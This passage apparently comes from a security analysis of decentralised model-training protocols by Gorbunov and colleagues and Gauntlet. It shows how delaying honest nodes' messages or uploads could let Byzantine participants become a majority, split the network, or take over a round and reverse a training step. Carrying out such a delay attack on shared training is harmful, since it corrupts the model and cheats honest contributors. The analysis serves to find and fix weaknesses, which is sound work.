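| Delayed messages between separate honest pairs | Honest nodes left | Byzantine nodes left | Byzantine share |
|---|---|---|---|
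| 0 | 9 | 7 | 44% |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 50% |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 58% |

After two late messages, the Byzantine nodes are a majority, although none has sent anything false. Gorbunov and colleagues consider false accusations and nodes that refuse to send data, but not an adversary who delays messages between honest nodes.

Broadcasts have a similar problem. Nodes ban anyone who fails to broadcast a hash when required, without consulting one another, because they all rely on the same broadcasts. But the protocol's only assumption about delivery is that a broadcast will eventually reach every honest node. If a hash reaches half of the nodes before the deadline and the other half after it, the two halves can ban different nodes and continue with different models.

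Public data would allow a milder rule, which Gorbunov and colleagues do not propose. If a gradient is late, the recipient could recompute it from the public seed and check it against the hash, so neither node would have to leave. The rule would need a limit, because a Byzantine node could send nothing and make others do its work.

### What a late upload costs in Gauntlet

Gauntlet penalises mistimed uploads gradually. Participants must upload their updates during a short window at the end of each round. The validator ignores uploads outside this window and multiplies part of the sender's score by 0.75, which lowers the whole score by the same factor. It checks the 15 current contributors every round, so the penalties for several late uploads in a row compound quickly. The score recovers only when the validator happens to pick that participant for a full evaluation. Each evaluation replaces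 a fraction 1 − γ of the penalised part of the score with the new result.

The table shows the effect on an honest participant that starts with a full score, assuming that γ is 0.9, that its rating stays the same and that every later evaluation goes well. Payment grows with the square of the difference between the participant's score and the lowest score, assumed here to be zero.

| Late uploads in a row | Score | Payment compared with before | Evaluations needed to return to 90% of the full score |
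|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 56% | 9 |
| 3 | 42% | 18% | 17 |
| 5 | 24% | 6% | 20 |
| 10 | 6% | 0.3% | 22 |

With 25 active participants and five evaluations per round, each participant gets a full evaluation about once every five rounds. Recovering from one late upload then takes about 45 rounds.

An adversary could use this to take over a round. Suppose the 15 contributors are honest, and the adversary runs eight participants that have so far worked honestly and rank just below them. It delays the uploads of eight contributors for a few rounds, until their scores fall and its own participants replace them. The adversary then supplies eight of the 15 updates, and because Gauntlet scales all updates to the same length, these eight can outweigh the other seven and reverse the step. The validator would lower the scores of the adversary's participants as it evaluated their updates, but it evaluates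 only five participants per round.

Participants who only want money also have a motive to delay a rival's upload, since doing so increases their own share of the payment. A short window makes this easier, because the attacker needs to disrupt the rival's connection for only a small part of each round. But participants exchange updates through cloud storage and never connect directly, so an attacker may find it hard to learn which connection to disrupt.

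Lidin and colleagues do not discuss an adversary who delays honest uploads. They address the related problem of disagreement about the time by using the blockchain as a common clock and relying on the storage provider's timestamps. The timestamps show when an upload arrived but not why it was late. They also write that the scoring encourages participants to maintain a reliable connection to the cloud provider, which treats lateness as something the participant can control.

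The validator could ignore late updates without lowering the sender's score. A delayed honest participant would then lose one round's contribution instead of dozens, but participants that are often late would keep their places. The deadline also limits copying, so it can't simply be removed. Without it, a participant could wait for the others' updates and submit one of them as its own.

Open runs also cannot easily use the standard remedy for asynchronous networks, waiting for n − f updates. This requires a known list of n participants and a limit f on how many of them are Byzantine. When anyone can join or leave at any time, n keeps changing, and the organisers have no firm basis for choosing f.
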